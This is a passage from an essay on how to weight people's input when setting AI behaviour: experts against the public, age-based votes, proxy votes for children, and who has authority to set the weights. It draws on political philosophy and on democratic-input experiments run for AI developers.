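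The philosopher Jason Brennan revived the idea in *Against Democracy* (2016), where he defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. He argues mainly by comparing voters to a jury. If jurors ignored the evidence and convicted someone out of prejudice, the defendant would have a right not to suffer the verdict. Elections also impose decisions on people who can't escape them, so Brennan thinks citizens have a right to competent decision-makers. He considers several schemes, including extra votes, an exam for voters, and a council of experts that can veto laws but not make them.

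David Estlund had already given two replies in *Democratic Authority* (2008). The first is that being right doesn't give a person authority over others. A dietician may know exactly what someone should eat, but that doesn't entitle the dietician to control their diet. The second is that political power needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people will disagree about who the wise are. Brennan answers that he isn't claiming authority for experts, only denying it to the incompetent. But someone still has to decide who is incompetent, and the people judged to be so have to live under the results.

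This reply is weaker against HealthBench than against Mill. A user can ignore a chatbot's advice or ask another one, so the physicians who set its standard aren't in charge of anyone's health. The reply is stronger when a model refuses to answer, or when experts write rules for a system that people can't avoid. It also matters whether the people given less weight consent, as the groups at 412 Food Rescue did when they chose to give the staff the most votes.

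Estlund's other reply is that educated people may share a bias. A group selected for education will differ from the population in class, race and much else, and its members may have blind spots that cancel the benefits of their education. Suppose 30 per cent of a large electorate is educated, and their class interest misleads them on some question, so that only 40 per cent of them choose the right answer, compared with 60 per cent of everyone else. With equal votes, the right answer wins with 54 per cent. If the educated have five votes each, as Mill suggested for professionals, it loses with 46 per cent. The educated could be much more accurate than others on average and still cause the wrong answer to win on every question that touches their interests.

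Brennan thinks statistics can correct for such bias. Under one of his proposals, everybody votes, takes a short test of political knowledge and records traits such as income and race. Statisticians then estimate how a public with the same mix of traits would have voted if everyone had scored full marks. A developer could do something similar with raters. The estimate removes the effect of recorded traits, but Estlund also worries about biases that nobody has identified and so nobody records. The method also assumes that the less informed members of a group would agree with the informed ones if they knew more, even though the informed ones may have sought out the information because they already had different views.

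None of this shows that the bias outweighs what experts know. It probably doesn't for questions like the dose of a medicine, where giving laypeople equal weight would be reckless. Estlund's objection is more convincing when the same people have broad power over many subjects, where the developer can't check their answers and their blind spots affect everything.

### Letting participants find the wisest values

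In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) try to benefit from expertise about values without choosing the experts beforehand. Participants say what they value and then judge whether one value is wiser than another. Their judgments form a moral graph, a network in which each arrow points from one value to another judged wiser in a particular kind of situation.

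Here, value A is "wiser" than value B for a person in a given context if the person no longer needs B after learning to choose by A. A may capture what was really important about B, or balance B against something else that matters. In the study, participants were asked about a child who wouldn't do his homework. They judged igniting curiosity wiser than instilling discipline because both aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity is the better way to reach it. They didn't rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, because neither captures what is important about the other.

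The procedure has four steps:

1. A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviews each participant about how a model should answer a difficult question. It asks what they pay attention to when making such choices and writes the answers on a "values card".
2. GPT-4 merges cards that express the same value.
3. GPT-4 picks pairs of values and writes stories about people who move from one to the other. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person became wiser. If most say yes, the graph gets an arrow.
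4. PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original search engine, ranks the values for each context.

PageRank gives every value a base score and lets it pass most of its score along its arrows. With the usual setting, and up to a common scale, the score of value $v$ is

$$R(v) = 1 + 0.85 \sum_{u \to v} \frac{R(u)}{n_u}$$

where the sum covers every value $u$ with an arrow to $v$, and $n_u$ is the number of arrows leaving $u$. If B and C each have an arrow to A, and A has one to D, then B and C score 1, A scores 2.70 and D scores 3.30. A has more direct support, with two arrows to D's one, but D wins because it improves on a value that improves on others. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this with hiring by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the chain of referrals.

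Everyone's judgment of a story counts equally, but an arrow from a highly ranked value counts for more than one from a low-ranked value. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that knowing how values relate could help with some of the impasses in social choice theory. PageRank avoids Arrow's theorem in a familiar way, by violating independence of irrelevant alternatives. If B and C were deleted, D's score would fall to 1.85, which would put it behind any rival with two arrows of its own.

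The trial of the method involved 500 people who matched the US population on age, sex and politics, and used questions about abortion, parenting and the weapons carried by rioters at the US Capitol. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, whose arrows were ignored. 89 per cent of participants thought their value's place in the graph was fair, which is impressive on a subject like abortion. However, participants judged only three stories each, which gives about 1,500 judgments in total, or at most 15 per arrow on average.

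There is much less evidence that expertise rises to the top. For the question about abortion, Klingefjord and colleagues counted women who had considered having one as experts. A language model found 60 conversations with such women, which yielded 20 different values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22 per cent of the conversations. As the researchers added more participants' judgments, it rose towards the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when they counted direct votes. This is one value on one question, and most of the women with this experience had expressed other values. Its rise also does not show that people recognised expertise, because a value can also rise by appealing to people who lack the experience.

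GPT-4 had a lot of influence over the result. It selected which values to compare, and Klingefjord and colleagues prompted it to write stories that made the change from one value to the other look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants. A good way to measure this would be to have some participants read a reversed story, from the supposedly wiser value to the other.

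The interviews can also lose what a participant meant. One woman first wrote that abortion was murder. The chatbot turned her answers into a card called "Religious Adherence", which said that ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that this should apply only to Christians, since helping people follow other religions would violate her own faith. The chatbot assured her that the card concerned only her own interactions, and she accepted it "only with fellow Christians". But the card did not include her restriction to Christians, and the graph was meant to guide a model for everybody. Part of the agreement may therefore come from leaving out the convictions people disagree on.

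Even so, the moral graph answers Estlund's first objection, because nobody receives authority for having a degree. An expert's value prevails only if other people read the case for it and agree that it is wiser. This also limits the method, because a wiser value doesn't prevail if most participants can't recognise it as wiser, just as poor judges in the voting model underrate the expert.

### Journalists and the public on a political video

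*Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2025) compared experts with the public on how a model should describe a political video. The researchers showed ten American journalists and media specialists a clip from a 2020 presidential debate and ChatGPT's summary of it. The journalists considered the summary accurate but lifeless. It left out the tone, the personal attacks and the conflict between the candidates, and didn't tell a story.

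The researchers then recruited 114 American users of generative AI, who discussed GPT-4's account of the clip with a chatbot and in groups. The users also wanted the account to convey the speakers' emotions, but they emphasized checked facts, clarity and neutrality more. One user suggested highlighting false statements in red and true ones in green.

The users voted on four options: keep the model as it was, provide more specific facts, add a way for users to give feedback, or analyse the speakers' emotions. In some groups everyone had the same number of tokens. In others a fifth of the members had four fifths of the tokens, which gave each of them 16 times as many as each other member. Some groups used quadratic voting, in which the number of votes is the square root of the tokens spent, so 4 tokens buy 2 votes. If everyone spends all their tokens on one option, quadratic voting reduces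 the 16-to-1 advantage to 4 to 1, and the favoured fifth has half the votes instead of 80 per cent.

Specific facts got the largest average share of tokens in all four conditions, between 33 and 43 per cent. Analysing emotions, which was closest to what the journalists wanted, came second each time with 24 to 31 per cent.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that concentrated voting power influenced the results, but their published averages can't show this. They calculated the percentage of each user's tokens that went to each option and averaged these percentages across users, so a user with few tokens counts as much as one with many. Each condition had only 26 to 30 people, so differences of a few percentage points between conditions could easily be due to chance. Participants rated political equality higher when tokens were equal, but average satisfaction was highest, at 4.17 out of 5, with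 quadratic voting and unequal tokens.

The extra tokens represented the influence of early adopters, not expertise, and the journalists never voted, so the study doesn't test expert weights. It does show why they would be hard to justify here. A journalist is better placed than most viewers to notice that a summary has missed an important exchange. But whether a summary should convey the drama of a debate or spare people from it depends on what those people want, and the journalists had a professional preference for a good story.

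### Facts for experts, trade-offs for the public

One compromise is to have experts settle factual questions while the public decides how to make trade-offs. The philosopher Thomas Christiano has defended a similar division for democracies, in which citizens choose the aims of policy and experts work out how to achieve them.

For a decision between two actions, the mathematics supports this surprisingly well. Nitzan and Paroush extended their result in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) to take account of the decision-maker's preferences as well as the advisers' competence. Say a chatbot must decide whether to send someone to hospital. Let $M$ be the harm of missing an emergency and $N$ the harm of a needless visit. If an emergency is as likely as not before anyone is consulted, the chatbot should recommend the hospital when

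$$\sum_{\text{says emergency}} w_i \;-\! \sum_{\text{says no emergency}} w_i \;>\; \log\frac{N}{M}$$

The experts' log-odds weights are all on the left, and the trade-off is on the right. Three physicians, each right 80 per cent of the time, have weights of 1.39. If one thinks a case is an emergency and two don't, the left side is −1.39, which means a 20 per cent chance of an emergency. If the public considers a missed emergency 20 times as bad as a needless visit, the right side is −3.00. The chatbot should then recommend the hospital, even though two of the three physicians don't think it is an emergency and nobody disputes their medical judgment. If the public considers a missed emergency only three times as bad, the right side is −1.10 and the chatbot shouldn't recommend the hospital.

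For this to work, the physicians must report whether they think it is an emergency or, preferably, how likely they think it is. If they report what they would advise, they have already applied their own trade-off. A physician who sends people to hospital at a 5 per cent risk will vote for the hospital in most doubtful cases, and adding the public's fear of missed emergencies would count the same concern twice. HealthBench's criteria combine the estimate of risk with the trade-off. The 5-point penalty for omitting a warning about neck pain reflects both how likely the symptoms are to be serious and how much the physician minds alarming people.

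Separating the normative criteria from the rest afterwards is difficult. *Does the Citation Matter?* tried leaving out the criteria about seeking care, identifying many of them by phrases such as "see a doctor". About 7 per cent of the answers then had no criteria for accuracy or completeness left. Researchers could ask the public to set the points for the normative criteria and leave the others to physicians, but they would first have to agree on which criteria are normative. The three models that classified HealthBench's consensus criteria labelled between 71 and 91 per cent of them normative, so how much the public and physicians each decide would depend on who or what classifies the criteria.

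The public may also need expertise to judge a trade-off. Someone who has never had a panic attack in an emergency room, or received the bill, may misjudge how bad a needless visit is. The women in the moral graph study who had considered an abortion knew things from experience that no medical qualification teaches. Such knowledge is a reason to ask patients, and perhaps to give people more weight on questions they have experience with, though they may disagree among themselves as much as physicians do.

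The division works best when experts can state probabilities, the possible outcomes are few, and people can understand what each would be like. Emergency referrals come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Summarizing a debate does not, because there are too many true things to say about it, and choosing among them means judging both what happened and what matters. Trade-offs also differ between people who accept the same facts. A patient for whom an ambulance costs a month's wages may reasonably accept a higher risk of missing an emergency than one who can call an ambulance for free, so a fixed number of points for recommending urgent care would suit only one of them.

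## Weighting by age

The argument for giving young people more weight is mostly that they will live with the result for longer. It doesn't depend on what they know, whereas physicians may deserve more weight on a medical question because they are more likely to be right.

No AI developer is known to weight contributors by age, except to make a sample match a population. The idea comes from elections. In 2019 William MacAskill, one of the philosophers who defended normalising scores by their spread, suggested weighting votes very roughly in proportion to the years each voter has left. His first version used these weights:

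| Age | 18–27 | 28–37 | 38–47 | 48–57 | 58–67 | 68 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If all six age bands had the same number of voters, the two youngest would have 52 per cent of the weight. The scheme would lower the effective age of the median US voter from 55 to 40, according to figures MacAskill credits to Zach Groff. MacAskill hoped politicians would then look further ahead, including on risks from advanced AI, but he thought the idea needed much more investigation before he could endorse it.

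Supporters of age weights make three distinct arguments. The first is that young people will live with the result for longer. The second is that they may care more about the long term. The third is that everyone is young once, so a weight that falls with age could still treat people equally over their whole lives. For AI, the first and third arguments conflict.

### Remaining years as a stake

Van Parijs (1998), in *The Disfranchisement of the Elderly, and Other Attempts to Secure Intergenerational Justice*, considers giving people one extra vote for every 25 years they can still expect to live. With American life expectancies from 1994, everyone would start with three votes at 18, lose one at about 27 and another at about 55.

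When Van Parijs applies the principle consistently, groups that live longer get more votes. American women could expect 50 more years until they were 30, and men until they were 24, so women would have an extra vote between those ages. Educated people live longer and would also get more votes. White men passed the 50-year threshold at 24, but Black men passed it at 16, before they could vote, so no Black man would ever have three votes. Van Parijs calls this simply unacceptable. He would keep the scheme only if everyone lost votes at the same ages, with age as a proxy for the life expectancy people would have without such inequalities. This is a sensible fix, but the weights would no longer reflect how long each person will live with a decision.

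Arandjelović, in *A Modest Proposal for Preventing the Votes of People with Short Life Expectancy*, a partly satirical article, takes the principle the other way. He sets each person's weight at

$$w = L - A$$

where $A$ is the person's age and $L$ is the age at which a statistical model, fed with personal data, predicts they will die. Income and wealth are among the best predictors of a long life, so power would pass to affluent voters, who could then vote for policies that made them more affluent still. Even the simpler version, which uses the national life expectancy for everyone, has an odd result. If $L$ is 80, someone aged 85 has a weight of −5, and their vote counts for the other side.

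The formula would also favour rich countries if it were applied to a chatbot used worldwide. Life expectancy at birth is about 85 years in Japan and, on United Nations estimates, about 55 in Nigeria, so a 30-year-old would have a weight of 55 in Japan and 25 in Nigeria. Life expectancy at birth understates how long a 30-year-old Nigerian is likely to live, but a better estimate would narrow the gap without closing it. Few people who like extra weight for the young would accept extra weight for rich countries, although the same reasoning supports both.

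How much a person's age affects their stake also depends on how long the decision lasts. Suppose people aged 20, 60 and 80 have 60, 23 and 9 years left to live. They would live with a 50-year decision for 50, 23 and 9 years, but with a two-year decision for about two years each. OpenAI published new editions of its Model Spec in April, September and October 2025. For rules that change this often, remaining years are a poor reason to weight people unequally, unless an early choice is hard to undo.

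### Do the young look further ahead?

Researchers often measure patience by offering people a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. John reviews this work in *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?* and finds no consistent pattern. Five of the studies he cites found that patience declines with age, six found that it increases, and three found no relationship. Many of the delays were shorter than a year, so these experiments provide little evidence about the effect of having five years left to live instead of fifty.

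Votes are more direct evidence. A study of 305 Swiss referendums found that a 20-year-old was 10 per cent more likely than an 80-year-old to vote for the environment. Older and younger voters also differed on issues such as school spending and unemployment benefits, but John points out that these differences probably reflect people's needs at their current stage of life. In another study, 1,213 Americans considered a state pension reform that would raise taxes and lower benefits for 5 or 40 years to avoid larger sacrifices later. Age had no discernible effect on their answers. People were put off mainly by doubt that the reform would work or that future politicians would stick to it.

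Some age gaps are much larger. Van Parijs reports that 64 per cent of voters under 30 supported abandoning nuclear power in a 1990 Swiss referendum, compared with 32 per cent of those in their fifties. But support rose to 46 per cent among the over-60s, which is hard to explain by how many years voters had left to live. He suggests that the very old may be more impartial about distant generations, since they also have less to gain from keeping things as they are.

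Stephanopoulos (2025), in *Give Young Adults the Vote*, cites American surveys in which 66 per cent of people aged 18 to 29 wanted stricter enforcement of environmental laws even if it meant losing jobs, against 50 per cent of voters aged 45 to 64. The gap was 18 points on whether the government should provide health insurance for everyone. These differences seem to reflect left-leaning politics more than far-sightedness, and young adults' politics change from one generation to the next. Stephanopoulos notes that extra votes for young adults would sometimes have helped Republicans in the past.

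Even where the gap is real, a ratio of 6 to 1 has only a small effect on the total. Suppose the six age bands are equally large and support for a policy falls steadily from 55 per cent in the youngest to 45 per cent in the oldest. MacAskill's weights would raise total support from 50 per cent, the result with equal votes, to 51.7 per cent. Whenever opinion changes steadily with age, his weights shift the total by one sixth of the gap between the youngest and oldest bands, so they change the outcome only on close questions.

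John concludes that extra votes for the young would do little to make governments more far-sighted. He proposes an advisory assembly of people under 40, chosen by lottery, who would each receive a pension bonus based on how well their advice had turned out. A new assembly would set the bonus 30 years later, knowing that its own successors would judge it. Members have to be young only so that they can expect to live long enough to collect the bonus, and the plan works even if young people are no more patient than anyone else.

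### Equal over a lifetime

The most interesting defence of age weights is that they needn't favour anybody in the long run. Adding up each year's weight from age 18 until death gives:

| Last full year of life | Equal votes | MacAskill's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 10 | 60 |
| 57 | 40 | 180 |
| 87 | 70 | 220 |

With equal votes, someone who dies after 87 has 75 per cent more voting power over a lifetime than someone who dies after 57. With MacAskill's weights the difference is only 22 per cent, because votes count for little in those extra years. Someone who dies after 27 still has only about a quarter of the lifetime voting power of someone who dies after 87, compared with a seventh under equal votes.

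Policy Options makes the related point that age discrimination differs from discrimination against women or ethnic minorities, because those groups are fixed, while everybody who lives long enough becomes old. A rule that treats the old differently therefore eventually affects everyone alike. The article adds that the rule must be phased in correctly, and this condition is a problem for the argument.

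Imagine that everyone lives to the end of age 87 and that the same number of people turn 18 each year. The average weight is then 220/70, or about 3.14, so a voter with a weight of 6 has 1.9 times an equal share of the vote. Someone who spends their whole adult life under the scheme collects 70 years' worth of equal shares, the same as under equal votes. People who are already adults when it starts collect less:

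| Age when the scheme starts | Lifetime total, in years' worth of equal shares |
|---|---|
| 18 | 70 |
| 28 | 61 |
| 38 | 55 |
| 48 | 52 |
| 58 | 53 |
| 68 | 56 |

When age weighting starts, people who are already old will have missed the heavy votes of youth, but people aged about 50 lose the most, because they had ordinary votes when young and will have light ones for the rest of their lives. MacAskill suggested delaying the start by 20 years, which would make the scheme easier to pass but would only shift the loss to people born later. Letting existing adults keep the average weight for life would work better. Their share of the total vote would dip as heavily weighted young voters joined the electorate, but never below about 80 per cent of what it would be with equal votes.

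People also have a reason to abolish the scheme once they have benefited from it. A 48-year-old has the equivalent of 22 years of equal votes left under the weights, but would have 40 if the country returned to equal votes. Even a 28-year-old would go from 51 to 60. Anyone over 18 who cares only about their own total would therefore vote to end the scheme. That includes young people who had just been promised equal influence over their lifetimes, because they would gain by breaking that promise to those who come after them.

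The philosopher Bidadanure separates inequality between age groups from inequality between birth cohorts. Weights that fall with age treat age groups unequally, but this can even out as people grow older. Starting or stopping the scheme also treats birth cohorts unequally, and ageing doesn't even this out because people stay in the same cohort for life.

The lifetime argument fails for a developer who runs a single survey, because the unequal weights never even out. A 70-year-old with a weight of 1 didn't have a weight of 6 in an earlier survey, and a 20-year-old with a weight of 6 won't have a lower weight in a later one.

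Frequent revision of AI rules could restore the argument only if developers consulted the public at each revision and kept the same weights for decades, so that people could take part at 25, 45 and 70. OpenAI revises its Model Spec far more often than it surveys the public about it. Very few people would get even one turn. If OpenAI surveyed 1,000 randomly chosen adults from around the world every year, a person's chance of taking part at some point in 70 years would be about 1 in 80,000. Even if equal chances over a lifetime are fair enough, as they are in a lottery, people who had already passed the younger ages when consultation began would lose out, especially if the early decisions mattered most. They include everyone who was already 28 when ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

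Revising the rules every year or two lets people take turns, but it also undermines the argument from remaining years, because the young then have no greater stake than the old in any one edition. The young do have a greater stake in rules that last for decades, but then the old won't get another turn. A supporter of age weights for AI can therefore rely on turn-taking or on remaining years, but not on both for the same rule.

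### Other ways to reduce the power of the old

Van Parijs looks at seven ways of shifting electoral power from older to younger people. The bluntest is to take away the vote at 70, which a visiting professor in California demanded in 1970 out of annoyance with conservative retirees. A government could also lower the voting age, hold elections in which only certain age groups vote, or give younger people more votes. It could make voting compulsory only for the young, require a majority among younger voters as well as overall, or distribute campaign money according to how the young voted.

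He aims for fairness between generations and judges each method by its results. He rejects disfranchising the elderly, and supports votes for younger people and official guardians who speak for future generations. He also concedes that weights are a clumsy tool. If the old have been taking too much, a younger majority may do the same, and no fixed set of weights will keep the division fair.

The idea has recently become popular again. In *Gerontocracy in America* (2026), the law professor Samuel Moyn proposes ballots that lose value as voters age. The New Republic's reviewer objects that Moyn blames age for the effects of wealth, since the richest fifth of older American households hold nearly 90 per cent of their age group's wealth. Klemperer, in *An egalitarian answer to gerontocracy*, objects that extra votes for the young are plural voting, the system Mill wanted for the educated. He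 would instead make voting compulsory for everyone. In Britain's 2024 election, people aged 65 and over were almost twice as likely to vote as people under 25, so equal turnout would give the young more influence without changing anybody's weight.

This part of the case doesn't carry over to AI, because rater pools tend to be young. In PRISM, the dataset behind the sortition experiment, people under 35 outnumber those aged 65 or over by about seven to one. Under MacAskill's weights, the younger group would have at least 17 times the total weight of the older group, although it is only about one and a half times as large among US adults. A developer who wanted to favour the young would first have to give older raters extra weight to match the population, and then partly undo that correction.

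### Do age groups judge AI replies differently?

Age weights would change a model's behaviour only if age groups have different preferences. In 2023, Google researchers published DICES, a dataset in which more than 100 Americans rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. It records each rater's age group, gender and ethnicity. Since everyone saw the same conversations, differences between age groups can't come from differences in what they read. But with about 100 raters split into three age groups, two groups have to differ by more than 20 percentage points on a conversation before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. DICES also predates today's models, and its small groups make it better suited to finding broad tendencies than to setting an age weight for a particular kind of reply.

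More recent work has concentrated on traits other than age. Ali and colleagues found gaps between models trained on ratings from people of different gender, politics and race, but the effect of age cannot be inferred from these gaps.

Age can also affect what people ask. In PRISM, where participants wrote their own prompts, those aged 55 and over were more likely to bring up elections and travel, while those under 25 were more likely to ask about relationships and finding a job. Giving young people extra weight would therefore train the model more on job hunting and less on elections, even if both groups liked the same replies. A developer could avoid this by having every age group rate the same prompts.

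It would make sense to measure how much preferences differ by age before arguing about how to weight them. If 70 per cent of the youngest band and 40 per cent of the oldest prefer a blunt reply to a gentle one, with a steady decline in between, MacAskill's weights would raise support for the blunt reply, already the majority preference, from 55 to 60 per cent. An age gap might also reflect how much experience people have with chatbots. In that case it could disappear within a few years, and a weight based on age would remain after the reason for it had gone.

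### Speaking for children

The youngest users usually have no weight. The raters in PRISM were adults, as were the Americans who wrote the constitution used to score the sortition models. Developers do write rules for teenagers. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, after showing them to outside experts, including the American Psychological Association. Consulting psychologists, who may well know what is good for teenagers, isn't the same as asking teenagers what they want.

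In elections, one answer is to let parents vote on their children's behalf, often called Demeny voting after the demographer Paul Demeny, who suggested it at the end of a 1986 article on low birth rates. *Family Voting as a Solution to Low Fertility* (Jäger 2018) traces the idea to France in 1850, when the poet Alphonse de Lamartine imagined fathers voting for their whole household. Van Parijs knows of such a vote only in two French protectorates, Tunisia and Morocco, where fathers of four or more children briefly had a second vote between the world wars. Belgium had a similar system from 1893, when it gave an extra vote to married or widowed men who paid tax, most of whom had a child at home. Germany's parliament rejected motions for parental voting in 2003 and 2008. Opponents there called it plural voting in disguise, because parents could use a child's vote to support their own party.

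Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025) have revived the proposal for the United States. *Enfranchising children through proxy voting*, by Rizzolli, Trombetta and colleagues, presents a mathematical model in which proxy voting raises both the birth rate and spending on the future, such as education. No country has tried it on a large enough scale to test this prediction.

Stephanopoulos agrees that children should be represented but doubts that parents would do it well. In surveys from 2018, 70 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 wanted the government to do more to solve problems, compared with 53 per cent of Generation X, which then included the typical parent. He would give children's votes to the young adults in their neighbourhood, whose views are closer to the children's. In a place with 150 children and 100 adults under 30, each young adult would cast 2.5 votes. This also weights votes by age, but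 the weight depends on the number of people who can't vote, not on how long anyone will live.

Fishkin (2025) thinks that every voter is entitled to an equal vote, and would let teenagers vote for themselves. His solution suits AI developers even better than it suits governments, because a developer can survey 15-year-olds with only their parents' consent and suitable prompts, without a constitutional amendment.

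Somebody still has to answer for younger children, and the wording of the request may affect the answers. John cites a Japanese survey in which parents who were asked to cast a vote for their child chose a different party from their usual one in a sizable minority of cases. A developer could likewise ask parents to rate each reply twice, once for themselves and once for their child. For teenagers, it could compare the parents' second ratings with the teenagers' own to find out how far to trust parents who answer for children too young to ask.

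## Who may set the weights

Somebody must have the authority to set weights for age, region or expertise. One way to look for that authority is to let people vote under different weights and ask how democratic the process seemed. In 2023, OpenAI funded such an experiment through a programme that gave ten teams $100,000 each to work on democratic ways to set rules for AI.

### An experiment with unequal votes

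In *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues recruited 183 people, half from the United States and half from countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. Some had visual impairments. The participants looked at an image that OpenAI's DALL·E had made of a nurse helping a CEO, discussed stereotypes with a chatbot and with one another, and voted on how the model should handle prompts that leave such details open.

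The researchers varied the voting method and the distribution of tokens. Some participants voted by weighted ranking and others by quadratic voting, in which each extra vote takes more tokens than the last. In some groups everyone had the same number of tokens, while in others a fifth of the members, described as early adopters, had 80 per cent of them. Each of the four combinations had 44 to 47 participants, but the published vote shares cover only 102 people, in groups of 24 to 27. The table shows the average percentage of their own tokens that people gave to each option.

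| Option | Quadratic, equal tokens | Quadratic, unequal | Ranked, equal | Ranked, unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current model | 16 | 9 | 15 | 11 |
| Use additional user information | 16 | 15 | 25 | 28 |
| Track and apply user preferences | 32 | 34 | 32 | 30 |
| Add flags or tags to requests | 26 | 26 | 21 | 23 |

The voting method seemed to affect how much people gave to the four options (p = 0.022), mainly because people using quadratic voting gave about 11 percentage points less to the second option. But this effect was not statistically significant when the analysis included an interaction between voting method and token distribution. The researchers describe an effect of voting power among blind users as significant, although its p-value was 0.08.

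Overall, unequal tokens had no detectable effect on the votes (p = 0.63). As in the study of the political video, the averages count everyone once, so the test measures only whether people with unequal tokens divided them differently. It doesn't measure whether the extra tokens changed which option won, so it doesn't show that unequal weights are harmless. In a group of 25, five people would hold 80 per cent of the tokens, and the winner would depend mostly on what those five wanted.

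Token distribution did affect how people saw the process. People in the equal groups rated it 0.28 points higher on electoral democracy, on a five-point scale, and were much less worried about unexpected outcomes. People rated quadratic voting 0.39 points fairer than ranking, but 0.22 points lower on participatory democracy. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarizes the finding as a preference for methods that register strength of feeling and give everyone an equal say. That reading is reasonable, but the data are noisy. The survey had 23 measures, so for each factor tested, about one would look significant by chance alone. Three of the published coefficients also have the opposite sign from the text's description.

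A procedure can also seem democratic without being legitimate. It is legitimate if people who dislike its result still have reason to accept it, and philosophers disagree about what could give them that reason.

### Equality, inclusion and stakes

The most familiar answer is political equality, which gives everyone the same say. *Authority, Equality and Democracy* argues that an authority's legitimacy depends partly on fairness, and that fairness in politics requires distributing power equally. The philosophers Niko Kolodny and Elizabeth Anderson also defend equal votes, because they want people to relate to one another as equals. Someone whose vote counts twice seems to have a kind of rank over everyone else.

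The best objection to equal weights concerns minorities that always lose. If nine tenths of contributors vote together on every question, the other tenth never changes a result, even though all the votes are equal. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that majority rule can therefore violate political equality, because it overlooks the power people have simply by belonging to a large group. In every session run by another team in OpenAI's programme, a few people thought it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, and majority votes kept producing results they strongly opposed.

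The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. For AI this could be a very large group, since a rule about helping with computer intrusion affects people who have never used a chatbot. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that who is affected depends on what is decided, so nobody can draw up the list of voters before the vote. His solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to including everybody. The principle also doesn't settle how much say each person should have, such as whether someone whose livelihood depends on a decision should have more say than someone who would barely notice it.

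In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people's power should be proportional to their stakes. They defend equal votes in national elections as a special case in which stakes are roughly equal. They point out that every real election uses unequal weights, since outsiders have a weight of zero. In their view, equal power can be disrespectful when stakes clearly differ, because it lets people who hardly care overrule people with much to lose. Giving people more power over what mainly concerns them also increases their autonomy.

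Their third argument is mathematical. They set a separate weight for each pair of options, equal to how much the person would gain or lose if one replaced the other. Suppose three people value replies a, b and c as follows, on a scale that we can compare between people:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Second person | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Third person | 2 | 0 | 10 |

With equal votes, the result is a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. With weights equal to stakes, b beats a by 10 to 3, because the second person has far more at stake between those two than the others do. b also beats c by 14 to 10, and c beats a by 13 to 10. The cycle disappears, and the order b, c, a matches the totals of 19, 15 and 12. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that this always happens if people vote for their own interests. The result still holds if gains to badly off people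 count for more. A vote is needed even when the stakes are known, because the size of a stake doesn't reveal which option the person favours.

But someone has to measure the stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that feeling strongly about an issue isn't enough, and that a general theory of justice should determine the stakes. People who disagree about justice will then disagree about the weights. A parent may think that a chatbot's willingness to write erotica threatens their child's upbringing, while an adult user may consider it only a private choice. To weight their votes, the developer must first decide how far each of them is right, which is much of what the vote was meant to settle.

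Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, also think votes should have different weights but reject Brighouse and Fleurbaey's way of setting them. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* answers Kolodny and Anderson by arguing that weights based on stakes need not create a hierarchy. This argument is more convincing when different people have high weights on different questions, so that someone who counts double on accessible travel counts for less on tax law. If the same people had more at stake on nearly every question, their higher weight would look much more like rank.

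Brighouse and Fleurbaey give experts no extra votes when people's interests conflict. Experts may still have more influence, but only by persuading others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey wouldn't give parents extra votes either, because they think the whole electorate can look after children's long-term political interests.

### Why a vote can't settle the weights

A developer who tries to settle this disagreement by a vote must first choose weights for that vote. Suppose a panel has 60 older and 40 younger members, the proposal is that younger members should count double, and everyone votes for their own age group. With equal weights, the proposal loses by 60 to 40. If younger members already count double, it wins by 80 to 60. In each case, the vote confirms the weights the developer started with. An earlier vote to choose the starting weights would also need weights, as would any vote before it.

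Baum (2020) makes a broader argument about AI systems that are meant to follow society's combined moral views. Society has no single combined view waiting to be found, because the result depends on three sets of decisions:

- **Standing:** whose views count.
- **Measurement:** how to find out what those views are.
- **Aggregation:** how to combine them.

Designers must make these decisions themselves, because an AI can't follow an instruction to do what people want until someone has specified which people and what counts as evidence of what they want. For the panel of 100, the developer had already decided to exclude 15-year-olds, to ask for yes-or-no answers rather than ratings, and to let a bare majority win. Changing any of these decisions could have changed the result.

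Averaging the weights that participants proposed at 412 Food Rescue was also a decision about aggregation.

Deciding whose views count can also create bad incentives. Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could try to change the views being combined, or even use fertility policy or genocide to change who exists to hold them. More ordinary manipulation, such as a campaign to recruit sympathetic raters, is much more likely.

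### Rules that would choose themselves

Perhaps a voting rule could justify itself by winning under its own procedure. Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, studied rules that pass this test. Suppose everybody knows which option each rule would pick, and so ranks the rules by their results. A rule is universally self-selective if it chooses itself from any finite set of rival rules, whatever people's preferences are. (If two rules would pick the same option, people may rank them either way round.)

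The three blocs from the discussion of Arrow's theorem show how a rule can fail to select itself. Their weights are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and they rank the replies a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. The Borda rule picks b, while counting first choices picks a. If the blocs use Borda to choose between these two rules, Borda loses by 0.65 to 0.35, because the first and third blocs prefer a to b. Counting first choices can fail too. If the third bloc ranked c, b, a instead, the two rules would still pick the same replies as before, but blocs with 0.60 of the weight would prefer Borda.

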